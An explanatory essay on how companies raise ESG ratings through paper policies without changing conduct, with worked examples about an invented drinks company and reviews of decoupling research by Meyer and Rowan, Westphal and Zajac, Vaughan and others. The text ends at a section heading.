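# Symbolic Compliance and Decoupling in Corporate Responses to Ratings

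## What corporate ratings measure and what it means to comply on paper

Investors, customers and campaigners use published ratings to judge how companies treat the environment, their workers and the public. A rated company can raise its score by changing what it does or by changing what it has on paper, such as by adding a policy, forming a committee or rewriting a report. Organizational sociologists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between what a company has on paper and what it does. For example, Merrow Bottling, an invented drinks company, draws three litres of fresh water for every litre of drink it sells. One January it publishes a two-page water efficiency policy, and its environmental score goes up at the next update, but two years later it still draws as much water per litre sold.

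The rating firm's analysts checked whether Merrow had a policy, and it did, so the firm made no mistake and nobody at Merrow has lied.

### Who rates companies, and what a low score costs

The best-known corporate ratings are ESG ratings, scores of a company's environmental, social and governance performance that rating firms sell mainly to investors. (AI developers now face similar safety scorecards.) In *ESG Ratings*, the Stanford researcher Brian Tayan describes a fragmented industry whose firms mostly started in other businesses. MSCI compiles stock indexes, ISS advises shareholders on how to vote, and Sustainalytics belongs to Morningstar, which rates funds. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) put the number of providers at 160 or more in *ESG Ratings Management*. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG, 2026) says it holds ESG data on over 17,000 companies.

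In one survey that Tayan cites, 88 percent of investment professionals used third-party ESG ratings somewhere in their work. Companies use them too, since a good rating supports their claims about themselves.

Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, collect earlier findings on what a bad score does. After MSCI downgraded companies, US funds with an ESG mandate cut their holdings. When Sustainalytics changed its method, the shares of downgraded companies fell by an abnormal 1.08 percent within a month. A change in scoring at Refinitiv, the rater that has since become part of LSEG, went with a rise of about 10 percent in the loan spreads of affected companies. (A spread is the margin a borrower pays over the benchmark interest rate, so a 10 percent rise turns 2.0 points into 2.2.)

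These sums are not ruinous. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also note that mutual funds ignored the Sustainalytics change and that small investors drove the response. But a two-page policy takes someone only a few days to write, so even a small penalty can make it worthwhile.

Raters and their customers agree less about what the score should measure. Tayan distinguishes two views. Most individual investors probably think a rating measures the company's effect on the world, while most rating firms think it measures the danger that environmental and social problems pose to the company's finances. MSCI's chief executive conceded to *Bloomberg Businessweek* that ordinary investors in ESG funds don't know his ratings measure this financial risk. The two views could lead to different ratings for Merrow. Only the three litres matter if the rating measures the company's effect on the river. But a written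 plan may make a company safer from the risk that a drought closes a plant, even if it uses water at the same rate as a company without one.

Some raters say openly that they score management. In its methodology, LSEG (2026) describes its newest ESG Scores as an assessment of the policies, systems and processes a company uses to handle its risks, so it discloses that these scores reward policies.

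### The arithmetic of a rating

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

R is the company's rating, sᵢ is its score on indicator i (one of the items the rater scores), and wᵢ is that indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a rater scores drinks companies on water using three indicators, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Indicator | Kind | Weight | Merrow before | Merrow after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
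| Has published a water efficiency policy | Document | 0.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Plant managers review metered water use every month | Procedure | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh water drawn per litre of drink, against peers | Outcome | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |

Before the policy, Merrow's rating is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. Afterwards it is 30 + 0 + 8 = 38. To gain the same 30 points by saving water, Merrow would have to climb from 20 to 95 on the third indicator, from near the bottom of its industry to near the top. A company that cares only about R will look for the largest wᵢΔsᵢ per pound spent, where Δsᵢ is the gain it can get on indicator i, and for Merrow that comes from adopting the policy.

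The labels in the second column depend on what a company would have to change to earn the points honestly. For a document indicator, it only has to publish or sign a text. A procedure indicator requires people to do something and keep doing it, such as holding reviews, running risk assessments or training staff. An outcome indicator measures results, such as water drawn, injuries or emissions.

In practice, the first two kinds are hard to tell apart. LSEG uses only public information, so its analysts rely on what a company has published to record whether it has carried out a health and safety risk assessment. When outsiders cannot see a procedure, the analysts have only a sentence about it in an annual report. Outcome figures also come from the company, but somebody might at least catch a false one. Sustainalytics divided its indicators differently, into preparedness, disclosure and performance.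 Cornaggia and Cornaggia point out that a company could satisfy many of the preparedness indicators by drafting a policy, for instance on money laundering or data privacy.

Only a minority of rating metrics measure outcomes. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* classified more than 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, 68 percent of them capture policies and activities that companies report themselves, and 30 percent measure outcomes. For labour and human rights, Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025) puts the self-reported share at over 80 percent. These figures are counts of metrics, and a rater can weight a few metrics heavily, so they don't show how much of a company's score depends on self-reported policies and activities.

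### How a yes becomes a number

For its older product, the D&A ESG Scores, LSEG asks, among other things, whether a company has a water efficiency policy. It records 1 for yes and 0 for no or no answer. LSEG then converts the 1 into a percentile within the company's industry. It adds the number of peers with a worse value to half the number of companies with the same value (including the company itself), then divides by the number of companies that have a value.

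If Merrow is in a group of twelve companies and five of the others already have a policy, each of those five scores (7 + 5/2)/12 = 0.79, and the other seven, including Merrow, score 0. When Merrow publishes its own policy, its score rises to (6 + 6/2)/12 = 0.75, and the five early adopters fall to 0.75 too. In general, if k companies out of n have the policy, each of them scores 1 − k/(2n). The score for having a policy therefore falls as more companies adopt one, from nearly 1 when only one company in a large industry has it to 0.5 when they all do. A company without a policy always scores 0, so even the last holdout gains 0.5 by publishing one. LSEG adds up these item scores within a category and ranks the companies again by their totals.

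LSEG's newer ESG Scores use twelve equally weighted water indicators, and a company scores 1 or 0 on each. A company earns one point for having a water efficiency policy and another for disclosing how much fresh water it withdraws, whatever the amount. Only one indicator depends on using little water, and that point goes to companies in the lowest quarter of their peer group for fresh water per dollar of revenue. A heavy user misses that point whether or not it publishes its figure, but it gains the disclosure point by publishing.

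LSEG converts the count into a whole number from 0 to 5. To guard against greenwashing, it caps a company's score at 3 unless the company meets a chosen indicator, which for water is a quantified target for reducing use. This is an odd safeguard, because a target is itself a document. In the health and safety theme, the cap applies unless a company has reported two years without an employee death, which it cannot honestly do just by drafting documents. The energy theme is more like water, in that eight of its thirteen indicators are enough for a 4 if they include an energy efficiency target. Only two of the thirteen compare a company's actual energy use with that of its peers.

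LSEG then combines the theme scores in a weighted sum. It treats water as critical for food and drink companies, so under its published weights water makes up about 27 percent of their environmental score. If disclosures raised Merrow's water score from 1 to 3, its environmental score would rise by a little over half a point out of five.

### Goodhart's law

Raters have a decent reason to score policies. Suppose that before raters gave points for water policies, the only drinks companies that wrote them were those whose engineers were already working to fix leaks. A policy would then have been a good sign of that work, and much easier to check than the work itself. Once policies earn points, companies without any such engineers write them too, and having a policy becomes a less reliable sign that the work is being done.

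In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to relationships involving the money supply that the authorities had hoped to use in setting policy. The best-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on audits of British universities.

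Goodhart's word "tend" leaves room for exceptions, and being measured can also push a company into real improvement. LSEG cites its own research to argue that scores for climate commitments and risk management are a useful signal of later cuts in emissions. LSEG sells the scores, so it has an interest in the claim, but outsiders can test it. LSEG now uses a version of the climate framework that also includes checks for evidence that companies are carrying out their plans, which suggests that the framework's designers saw the weakness of scoring commitments alone.

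### Decoupling, lying, delay and failure

Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. The gap can open because nobody carries out the policy, or because people carry it out and it does little good. Symbolic compliance means meeting a requirement in form, through documents, titles or committees, with little change in conduct. It usually produces decoupling, but decoupling can also arise without a rating or any wish to impress anybody, for instance when head office writes a sincere policy that staff at the plants never read.

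Neither term means lying. If Merrow reported two litres per litre while its meters showed three, an auditor with access to the meters could prove the statement false. The water policy contains no false figure. At worst it states an intention that Merrow's managers don't have, and outsiders can rarely prove what managers intend.

To an outsider, an honest delay looks the same as symbolic compliance. Suppose Merrow has ordered new bottle-washing machines that will arrive in eighteen months. Until then, it has a policy but its water use hasn't changed, as in the symbolic case. The difference is that Merrow also has a purchase order, a budget and a named engineer in charge.

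Failed effort is harder to classify. Merrow might install the machines and find that they save far less than the maker promised. For a year or so, that is a failure. It becomes decoupling, though at no single date, if Merrow then learns that the machines don't work but keeps running them and citing them in its reports.

### What an outsider has to observe

To establish decoupling, an outsider needs three things: the policy, the practice, and enough time for one to affect the other.

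The policy is the easy part, but its wording determines whether a gap between policy and practice can appear. No gap can appear if a drinks company says only "We aim to use water responsibly", because any conduct is compatible with that statement. The company could, however, fail to meet a commitment to cut its fresh water use per litre of drink by a fifth within three years.

Practice is harder for an outsider to measure, because the measure has to be independent of the policy and preferably of the rating too. Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared companies' ESG scores with a database of news reports about their misconduct and accidents, and with the US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of toxic chemical releases, which companies must report by law whether or not they are rated. Both sources are limited, because journalists miss some incidents and toxic releases have no bearing on most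 social or governance policies.

The choice of unit can also mislead. LSEG divides water use by revenue, so if Merrow raised its prices by a tenth and sold the same amount of drink, its water use per dollar would fall by about 9 percent without any change at the plants. Litres of water per litre of drink is a better measure here, and it is more useful still with data from before the policy, which would show whether Merrow was already improving. Even if the figure stays flat, it should be compared with figures from similar companies that adopted no such policy. If their water use rose because a drought spoiled the local supply and everyone had to filter more, Merrow's unchanged three litres might be an achievement.

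How long an outsider should wait before calling a policy decoupled depends on the practice. Cornaggia and Cornaggia followed toxic chemicals for up to two years after a score, while Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that companies new to sustainability reporting may take longer than that to show results in their carbon emissions. Merrow can easily mend leaking valves within two years, but replacing a bottling line may take longer. Before calling Merrow's policy decoupled at that point, an outsider should find out whether the company has ordered the new machines.

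## Why organizations adopt policies they do not carry out

Merrow wrote its water policy because a rater gave points for it. But schools, hospitals and government offices were adopting policies without carrying them out long before anybody sold ESG ratings, and sociologists developed their first explanations from those cases. The explanations disagree mostly about who knows that practice differs from policy. In one, the chief executive arranges the difference; in another, nearly everyone half-knows about it and avoids looking closely; and in a third, nobody in the organization is in a position to see it.

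### Structures that outsiders reward

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why formal organization, with its departments, job titles and written rules, kept spreading. The usual theory, which goes back to Max Weber, was that complicated work needs this structure for coordination. If so, people ought to follow the rules, but researchers repeatedly found that people broke them, that decisions were not carried out and that inspections were too vague to coordinate much.

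Modern societies share ideas about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand, though a myth in this sense need not be false. An organization that adopts the accepted structures finds it easier to get loans, donations and official approval, while one without them looks negligent. A building needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because the owner could otherwise face a charge of negligence. Similarly, a company may commission an econometric forecast that nobody reads or believes. The forecast still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, it helps managers show that they followed a prudent procedure.

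The accepted structures get in the way of the work. Some cost money. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige and perhaps grants, but it gets less teaching for each dollar. Others are too general, so a mandated curriculum may not suit a particular class. The structures can also contradict one another because they come from different sources. Everyone from government officials to individual teachers may claim to decide what a school teaches.

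Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization could respond when accepted structures don't fit its work, and they find a problem with each. It could refuse the structures, but it would lose the support that comes with them. It could follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but people would eventually notice that it couldn't cope. It could admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, but it would lose the credit it had gained by adopting that structure. Or it could promise reform, but that would imply that its present arrangements are no good.

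Decoupling, in its original sense, means that an organization keeps its formal structure but loosens the connection between that structure and the work. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't watch them closely. They define goals by category ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), so a hospital can count treatments without publishing a cure rate. Staff settle practical conflicts among themselves, sometimes against the rules, and inspections become rituals.

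Meyer and Rowan expect organizations in the same industry to have similar formal policies but to differ a good deal in what they do. This is a problem for a rater that mostly scores policies, because it would be measuring what differs least between companies.

### The logic of confidence

People inside and outside a decoupled organization still have to trust it. Meyer and Rowan attribute this trust to a "logic of confidence", in which everyone acts on the assumption that everyone else is doing their job properly. People protect this assumption through avoidance, discretion and overlooking, terms Meyer and Rowan draw from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people save face. A head teacher might stay out of a colleague's classroom, keep quiet about a complaint and let an odd set of marks pass. Inspecting the colleague would imply that he might be incompetent, so an inspection can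 damage confidence even if it finds nothing wrong.

Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also accept credentials and vague goals at face value, partly because that is more predictable than inspecting. A rating analyst does something similar when recording a 1 for Merrow's water policy without visiting a plant.

Decoupling need not involve fraud. Meyer and Rowan think that people who publicly commit themselves to an organization also try harder to make things work behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. In arguments about greenwashing, though, the word "decoupling" is usually an accusation.

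Meyer and Rowan's account fits best where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and even discredit it legally, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. Merrow's water use looks more like the car, because a meter measures it. However, they add that organizations can help make their own results harder to judge, as Merrow could by reporting its water use per dollar of revenue.

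### Talk, vague laws and visible offices

In the 1977 account, policy and work are mostly separate. The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson suggested that they can conflict. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) and later writing, he separates what an organization says, what it decides and what it does, and argues that each can satisfy a different audience. A city council might give speeches about clean air, vote for a traffic target and build a new road. He also claims that talk can make the matching action less likely, because critics who have received a statement press less hard for anything else. If he is right, Merrow's policy makes it less likely that anyone mends the valves, and a rater who gives points for the policy does harm beyond misinforming investors. The claim is hard to test, since nobody can observe what Merrow would have done without the policy.

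The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers to work out much of what compliance required. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued in a 1992 study that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written rules. Försterling, Jastram and Venturelli, in *How Governmental Regulation Shapes Micro-Institutional Coupling in the Field of Corporate Sustainability*, summarize her finding that employment laws often leave organizations enough room to comply symbolically while protecting management's interests. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, recount an earlier case study by Edelman and colleagues at a small liberal arts college, where the affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over actual hiring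 and promotion.

A rating indicator can be vaguer than a statute. For example, the indicator "Has a water efficiency policy" includes no requirements for the policy's content, so the companies that write the first such policies largely determine what counts as one.

More demanding rules can have a different effect. Försterling and colleagues studied a European Union directive that required large companies to report on environmental and social matters from the financial year 2017. They conclude in a preprint, based on 31 interviews with companies, consultants and auditors, that the directive tied formal structures more closely to one another and to the people responsible for them. But their evidence concerns changes inside companies, such as new processes and working relationships. An equal opportunity office is also a change inside a company, so Edelman would still ask what these changes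 led to.

### Incentive plans that granted nothing

For a long time the evidence for decoupling was mostly case studies, because it's difficult to observe what hundreds of organizations do after adopting a policy. James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied policies whose implementation could be measured. The first was the long-term incentive plan, which promises executives shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. American investors in the 1980s wanted executives' pay to depend more on results, but chief executives had reason to prefer less risk in their pay. A company could adopt a plan to please investors and then grant nothing under it.

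Many companies adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but made no grants under them. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 large US companies and found that unused plans were especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later adopters seemed to want the legitimacy. In their 2001 paper, they report that 54 percent of the plans led to no grants.

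Some companies adopted incentive plans for their chief executives but made no grants under them, apparently not because they were slow. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed 408 companies and looked for grants from the year of adoption to the end of the study period. Every company that made grants did so when it adopted the plan. Where companies used their plans, grants averaged 26 percent of total pay, so an unused plan spared the chief executive considerable uncertainty about pay.

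Westphal and Zajac found that share prices rose significantly even when companies adopted plans only symbolically, without using them. Symbolic adoption also deterred two other reforms, appointing a separate chair and adding outside directors, that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. This is about the closest evidence there is for Brunsson's claim that talk can replace action. Another explanation is that a chief executive strong enough to leave a plan unused is also strong enough to block a separate chair. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for how much control the board already had, which weakens that explanation but does not rule it out.

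Investors welcomed these plans even though they could have found out whether companies were carrying them out. Companies typically announced a new plan and its first grants in the same proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before a vote. Westphal and Zajac suggest that investors had to react quickly and were guessing how other investors would react, so they kept favoring the kind of plan that the market had favored before. This looks more like the polite overlooking that Meyer and Rowan describe than like deception.

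### Buybacks that bought little

Share repurchases gave them a second test. In a repurchase plan, or buyback, the board authorizes the company to buy a stated number of its own shares. Buying the shares gives shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. The plan doesn't fix when the company will buy, and managers can buy only a fraction of the shares, or none.

According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), which reports on a study by Westphal and Zajac, investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as ideas about good corporate practice changed. The 412 companies in another of their studies then adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

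In an average year with a plan open, a company bought 9 percent of the shares available under it. Under their earlier plans, companies had left an average of 57 percent of the authorized shares unbought. This average could come from a few abandoned plans or from many half-finished ones. The 54 percent figure for incentive plans measures something different, the share of plans under which companies granted nothing at all.

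To measure a chief executive's power over the board, Westphal and Zajac combined four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned, since directors with more votes can resist more

Companies with more powerful chief executives bought fewer shares, but the difference is small. In the main model, a one-point increase in the power index (roughly one standard deviation) is associated with buying 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares in a year, compared with an average of 9 percent. The simple correlation between power and purchases is stronger, at −0.22. Still, Westphal and Zajac overstate their results when they write that political factors strongly predict decoupling.

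Board ties seem to matter more. Suppose a company's directors also sit on the boards of other companies with buyback plans. The model predicts that the company would buy 2 percentage points less a year if those other companies had bought none of their authorized shares than if they had bought them all. Buybacks were also smaller where the connected companies, or the company itself, had left incentive plans unused. Directors and managers apparently learn from one policy that it can go unused without penalty, and they apply that lesson to others. The pattern was strongest at companies with powerful chief executives. The effect of the chief executive's power was about twice as large where the connected companies' buybacks were unusually incomplete (one standard deviation above average).

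A company may have innocent reasons for not finishing a buyback, such as a lawsuit, a price war or a research project that needs the cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power across hundreds of companies. This is a good defence of the correlations, but some of the 57 percent may still be ordinary changes of plan.

Companies with more institutional investors, such as pension funds and banks, bought less of what they had said they would buy, though the result weakens in the fullest model. Perhaps those investors cared about the formal signs of good governance and seldom checked whether companies followed through.

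### Policies that people carry out to little effect

An unused incentive plan is a case of policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) cites a harsher case, reported by Christian Aid in 2004, in which British American Tobacco had formal health and safety policies while labourers in Brazil and Kenya worked without protective clothing.

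Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers have concentrated on this kind of gap and missed a more common and consequential one, means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy but it does little for its goal. Suppose Merrow's plant managers review their metered water use every month. The reviews turn up dripping taps, but most of the water goes through old bottle-washing machines that no plant manager has the budget to replace. Merrow would now deserve its points for the monthly review but would still draw three litres of water per litre of product.

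They expect this gap where it's hard to tell whether the means produce the end, and they say it makes internal structures more complex, keeps reform going indefinitely and draws resources away from the core goal. At Merrow, head office might appoint a water data coordinator, redesign the review form every January and take up hours the engineers could have spent on the machines.

Means–ends decoupling is harder to count. Westphal and Zajac could look up whether a company had made grants, and they classed it as a substantive adopter if it had. Their classification doesn't show whether the grants achieved their intended purpose of making executives serve shareholders better. Research on corporate responsibility generally faces the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues for studying what companies' activities do for society and the environment, as well as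 whether companies carry them out.

### Deliberate and unplanned gaps

A chief executive who leaves an incentive plan unused presumably knows it. Crilly and colleagues doubted that decoupling in general works this way, because most policies must be carried out by many people with their own views. An executive at a multinational chemicals company told them, "we can't manage everything from the center".

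The study covered 17 multinational corporations in seven industries between late 2005 and early 2007. Within each industry, the researchers chose companies of similar size and geographic reach, including at least one that carried out its social responsibility policies and at least one that mostly didn't. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and trade unionists. They looked for combinations of conditions that went with decoupling, instead of estimating the effect of each condition alone. A company could partly meet a condition, so it might count as two-thirds of the way into the set of companies whose managers agree with one another.

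Both deliberate and unplanned decoupling turned up where parts of a company responded locally, without coordination across the whole firm. Which kind it was depended on the pressure from outside:

- **Outsiders know much less than managers do about what happens inside.** Managers' responses are then deliberate and depend on how they see their interests. Managers who see only a cost in compliance can fake it. Others may see an advantage in being trusted, in which case they have a reason to let outsiders in.
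- **Outsiders want incompatible things.** Responses then emerge without a plan, and they depend on how far managers agree in their reading of the situation. Managers who agree can still pull a company in one direction. Without agreement, each unit finds its own solution, and the company as a whole fails to do what its policy describes even though nobody decided that it should.

Plant managers could easily end up in the second situation if one campaign wants Merrow to save water and another wants it to go back to refillable bottles, which need washing.

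The sample shows that both kinds exist, but 17 companies picked for contrast can't show how common either one is. Using the sample to study ratings is also slightly circular, because Crilly and colleagues chose the companies with data from three social rating agencies, so the raters helped determine which ones counted as sincere. The researchers did check the ratings against interviews and internal documents, which most users of ratings don't do.

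### Structural secrecy

In unplanned decoupling, each manager still knows roughly what his or her own unit does. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a stranger case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and a popular explanation was that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly broken the safety rules.

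Vaughan concluded that NASA's staff had largely followed the rules before the Challenger launch. When earlier flights returned with damage, engineers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons, so each flight made further damage look more normal. Others did not see this drift because of what she called structural secrecy. Specialists understood little beyond their own component. Reports got shorter as they went up the hierarchy, so senior people received the conclusions without the doubts. Safety staff relied on information from the people whose work they were supposed to check.

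Structural secrecy at Merrow would not require anyone to deceive. The plant engineer knows that the meter doesn't measure water flowing through a bypass pipe but has never read the water policy. The sustainability manager wrote the policy and trusts the meter. A clerk in accounts pays a water bill that doesn't match the meter reading but has no reason to compare the two.

The accounts imply different things about what an investigator should find:

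| Account | Who knows about the gap | Where it should be widest | How people should react to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of confidence (Meyer and Rowan) | Many insiders, who tactfully don't discuss it | Where outsiders can't judge results | They keep the inspection superficial, and outsiders don't mind |
| Executive power (Westphal and Zajac) | The people at the top | Where a powerful chief executive would lose by carrying out the policy | Resistance comes from the top |
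| Muddling through (Crilly and colleagues) | Each unit knows its own part | Where outsiders' demands conflict and managers disagree | They give different answers at different sites |
| Structural secrecy (Vaughan) | Nobody sees the whole of it | In large organizations with many specialists | They cooperate, and the findings surprise them |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company, but the statistical evidence is lopsided. Westphal and Zajac tested policies that a few people at the top control, where structural secrecy could hardly arise. A chief executive can hardly fail to notice that an incentive plan has granted nothing, and finance staff know how many shares the company has bought back. A water policy or a safety framework (an AI developer's published policy on limiting severe risks from its models) needs hundreds of people to carry it out. The finding that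 powerful chief executives leave promises unkept may be a poor guide to policies like these.

How a rater should respond depends on whether executives are faking compliance. If they are, penalties for false assurances or a stronger board might work. Neither would help Merrow's sustainability manager, who believes the meter is accurate. She needs someone to compare the meter reading with the water bill.

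## Adopting the policies and committees that a rating rewards

Ratings give companies a simpler reason to adopt policies than most of the ones the sociologists describe, because a policy can be the cheapest way to gain points.

### Cost per point

In the January before Merrow wrote its water policy, its rating was 8 out of 100. It could gain 30 points in either of two ways. It could write the policy, which would cost £6,000 in a manager's time and a lawyer's fee, or it could spend £6 million on new bottle-washing machines, which would raise its score on the outcome indicator from 20 to 95. The machines would save £4 million in water and energy over ten years, so their net cost would be £2 million.

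| Option | Net cost | Points gained | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | £6,000 | 30 | £200 |
| Replace the machines | £2,000,000 | 30 | about £66,700 |

Merrow's best choice depends on how much each rating point saves it. Suppose it has £50 million in loans and every 30 points take 0.2 percentage points off the interest rate, roughly the size of the loan effect that followed Refinitiv's 2020 scoring change. Each 30 points then save Merrow £100,000 a year, or £1 million over ten years before discounting. At that rate, the policy would save more than 160 times its cost, while replacing the machines would lose £1 million, so Merrow writes the policy and keeps the old machines.

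The rater could try to fix this by changing the weights. The machines would break even if they earned 60 points, which would require raising the outcome indicator's weight from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the policy kept a weight of 0.1, Merrow would still write it, because it would earn 10 points at £600 each. Reweighting can make the machines worth buying, but a document indicator has to lose nearly all its weight before the document is no longer worth writing for the points.

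### When two tasks compete for the same hours

In this example the policy does not harm the river, because Merrow would have rejected the machines anyway. But rewarding one task can reduce the work done on another, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their model has an employer and a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

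A simplified version fits Merrow's sustainability manager, who can put effort p into paperwork and effort w into saving water. She gets a reward of a for each unit of paperwork and b for each unit of water work, and her effort costs her

C = ½p² + ½w² + kpw

The last term is what links the tasks. If k is positive, work on one makes work on the other more tiring. She does best for herself by choosing

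p = (a − kb)/(1 − k²) and w = (b − ka)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither comes out negative. Let k be 0.5 and b be 2. When a is 1, she does no paperwork and 2 units of water work. If a rater starts giving points for policies and a rises to 2, she does 1.33 units of each. Her water work has fallen by a third although the reward for it hasn't changed.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, an employer may do better to weaken the rewards for the measurable ones, or even pay a flat salary. A rater could similarly stop giving points for policies. But the result depends on the sign of k. If the manager has to find out where the water goes to draft a policy, the paperwork makes the work on water easier, k is negative, and points for policies increase both the paperwork and the work on water. The model doesn't show which case is more common.

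### When an indicator gains weight

Cornaggia and Cornaggia studied how companies' scores changed when Sustainalytics changed the weights on its indicators. Their working paper, dated June 2024, covers 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019. Each of its nearly 1.8 million observations is one company's score, from 0 to 100, on one indicator in one month. If companies try to earn more points, their scores on an indicator should improve when its weight increases.

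Scores drifted upward over the decade for all sorts of reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The regression therefore includes fixed effects, which are separate baselines that it estimates and subtracts:

- one for each company on each indicator, so that a company with consistently good data privacy doesn't look as if it is responding to a weight
- one for each company in each month, in case the company improved across the board
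- one for each indicator in each month, in case all companies improved on it at once

After these adjustments, a rise of one percentage point in an indicator's weight is associated with a score 0.90 points higher in the same month (standard error 0.43, just significant at the 5 percent level). Cornaggia and Cornaggia describe this as about 14 percent of a typical change, by which they mean the standard deviation of monthly changes in score, 6.56 points.

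An average gain of 0.90 points is small on a 100-point scale. Many indicators are yes-or-no questions, so the most common scores are 0 and 100, and the gain could mean that about one company in 110 went from no to yes while the rest didn't change. Most companies evidently don't rewrite their policies each time a rater adjusts a weight.

The result is also somewhat fragile. When Cornaggia and Cornaggia use the monthly change in weight instead of its level, the estimate falls to 0.54 and is significant only at the 10 percent level. When they use changes on both sides of the regression, it disappears, although a weaker relationship returns for increases in weight alone. It comes mainly from environmental indicators. The main regression also includes the weights one month earlier and one month later, and both have negative coefficients. For a lasting increase in weight, the three coefficients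 together imply a gain of 0.46 points in the month of the change and only 0.08 points afterward. The two negative coefficients are imprecise, so the fading may be noise, but the headline figure doesn't establish a lasting improvement.

The pattern across indicators fits the explanation that companies pursue the points that cost least to earn. Scores respond most on preparedness indicators, many of which a company can satisfy by drafting a policy, and less on disclosure and performance. Scores rise when an indicator gains weight but don't fall when it loses weight. This makes sense if companies respond by writing policies, since they have no reason to withdraw a policy once it is written.

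### Did the companies do it, or the rater?

The timing is odd, since a company that responded within the month would have had to learn about the new weight, write something and persuade Sustainalytics to count it. This is at least possible, because Sustainalytics sends companies a draft of their ratings for comment. But the companies may have done nothing, and Sustainalytics may have changed how it scored an indicator when it changed the weight.

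Scores became more volatile when weights rose, as they would if Sustainalytics had changed its scoring. Cornaggia and Cornaggia object that this doesn't explain why scores went up and not down. The objection is weak, because an analyst who starts looking harder for a policy will find more policies. Their fixed effects for each indicator in each month are a better defence, because they would have absorbed any change that made an indicator easier for every company at once. A change in scoring could therefore explain the results only if Sustainalytics made it for some companies and not others, and those were the companies whose weights rose. That could still have happened if it revised its method one industry at a time.

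The response is also stronger at companies where funds with words like "sustainable" or "climate" in their names own more of the shares, and at companies that earn more of their revenue in Europe. These companies have more to gain from a good score, and there is no obvious reason why a change in the rater's scoring would favour them. Cornaggia and Cornaggia admit that the pattern for the funds is "not stark", and their revenue figures come from a single snapshot in December 2022.

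Cornaggia and Cornaggia also cite a *Bloomberg Businessweek* review of 155 MSCI upgrades, which concluded that as many as half of the companies had done nothing except benefit from changes in method. They treat the review as evidence of ratings management, but it supports the rival explanation at least as strongly, because it shows a rater raising scores without any action from the companies. Ratings management remains the better explanation of the overall pattern, mainly because of the preparedness result, but they never observe a company writing a policy in response to a rating weight.

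The data go against another possibility, that Sustainalytics catered to companies by dropping indicators on which they did badly. Companies averaged 61.5 points on indicators in the month Sustainalytics dropped them, compared with 47.6 on new ones.

### Did conduct change with the scores?

To test whether the extra points reflected better conduct, Cornaggia and Cornaggia split each score into the part that the indicator's weight predicts and the remainder. The first part did not predict fewer damaging incidents over the next twelve months in RepRisk, a database of news reports on company misconduct. This was true for environmental, social and governance incidents, and remained true when they gave more weight to severe or widely reported ones.

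In the toxic release data, the only two links were among performance indicators, where a higher weight-driven score went with slightly less off-site treatment and transfer of toxic chemicals two years later. A one-standard-deviation rise in the predicted score went with reductions of at most 0.0051 standard deviations, which is too small to matter.

These results rule out a large improvement in conduct but are weaker evidence against a small one. If only one company in 110 changed anything, the change would hardly show up in the incident counts. The tests are also coarse, because a better policy on conflict minerals might improve a company's buying without affecting the total number of social incidents that reach the news. The part of the score unrelated to weights didn't predict fewer incidents either, which suggests that Sustainalytics' scores were a poor guide to later incidents whether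 or not a company had managed its score.

### A committee on pay

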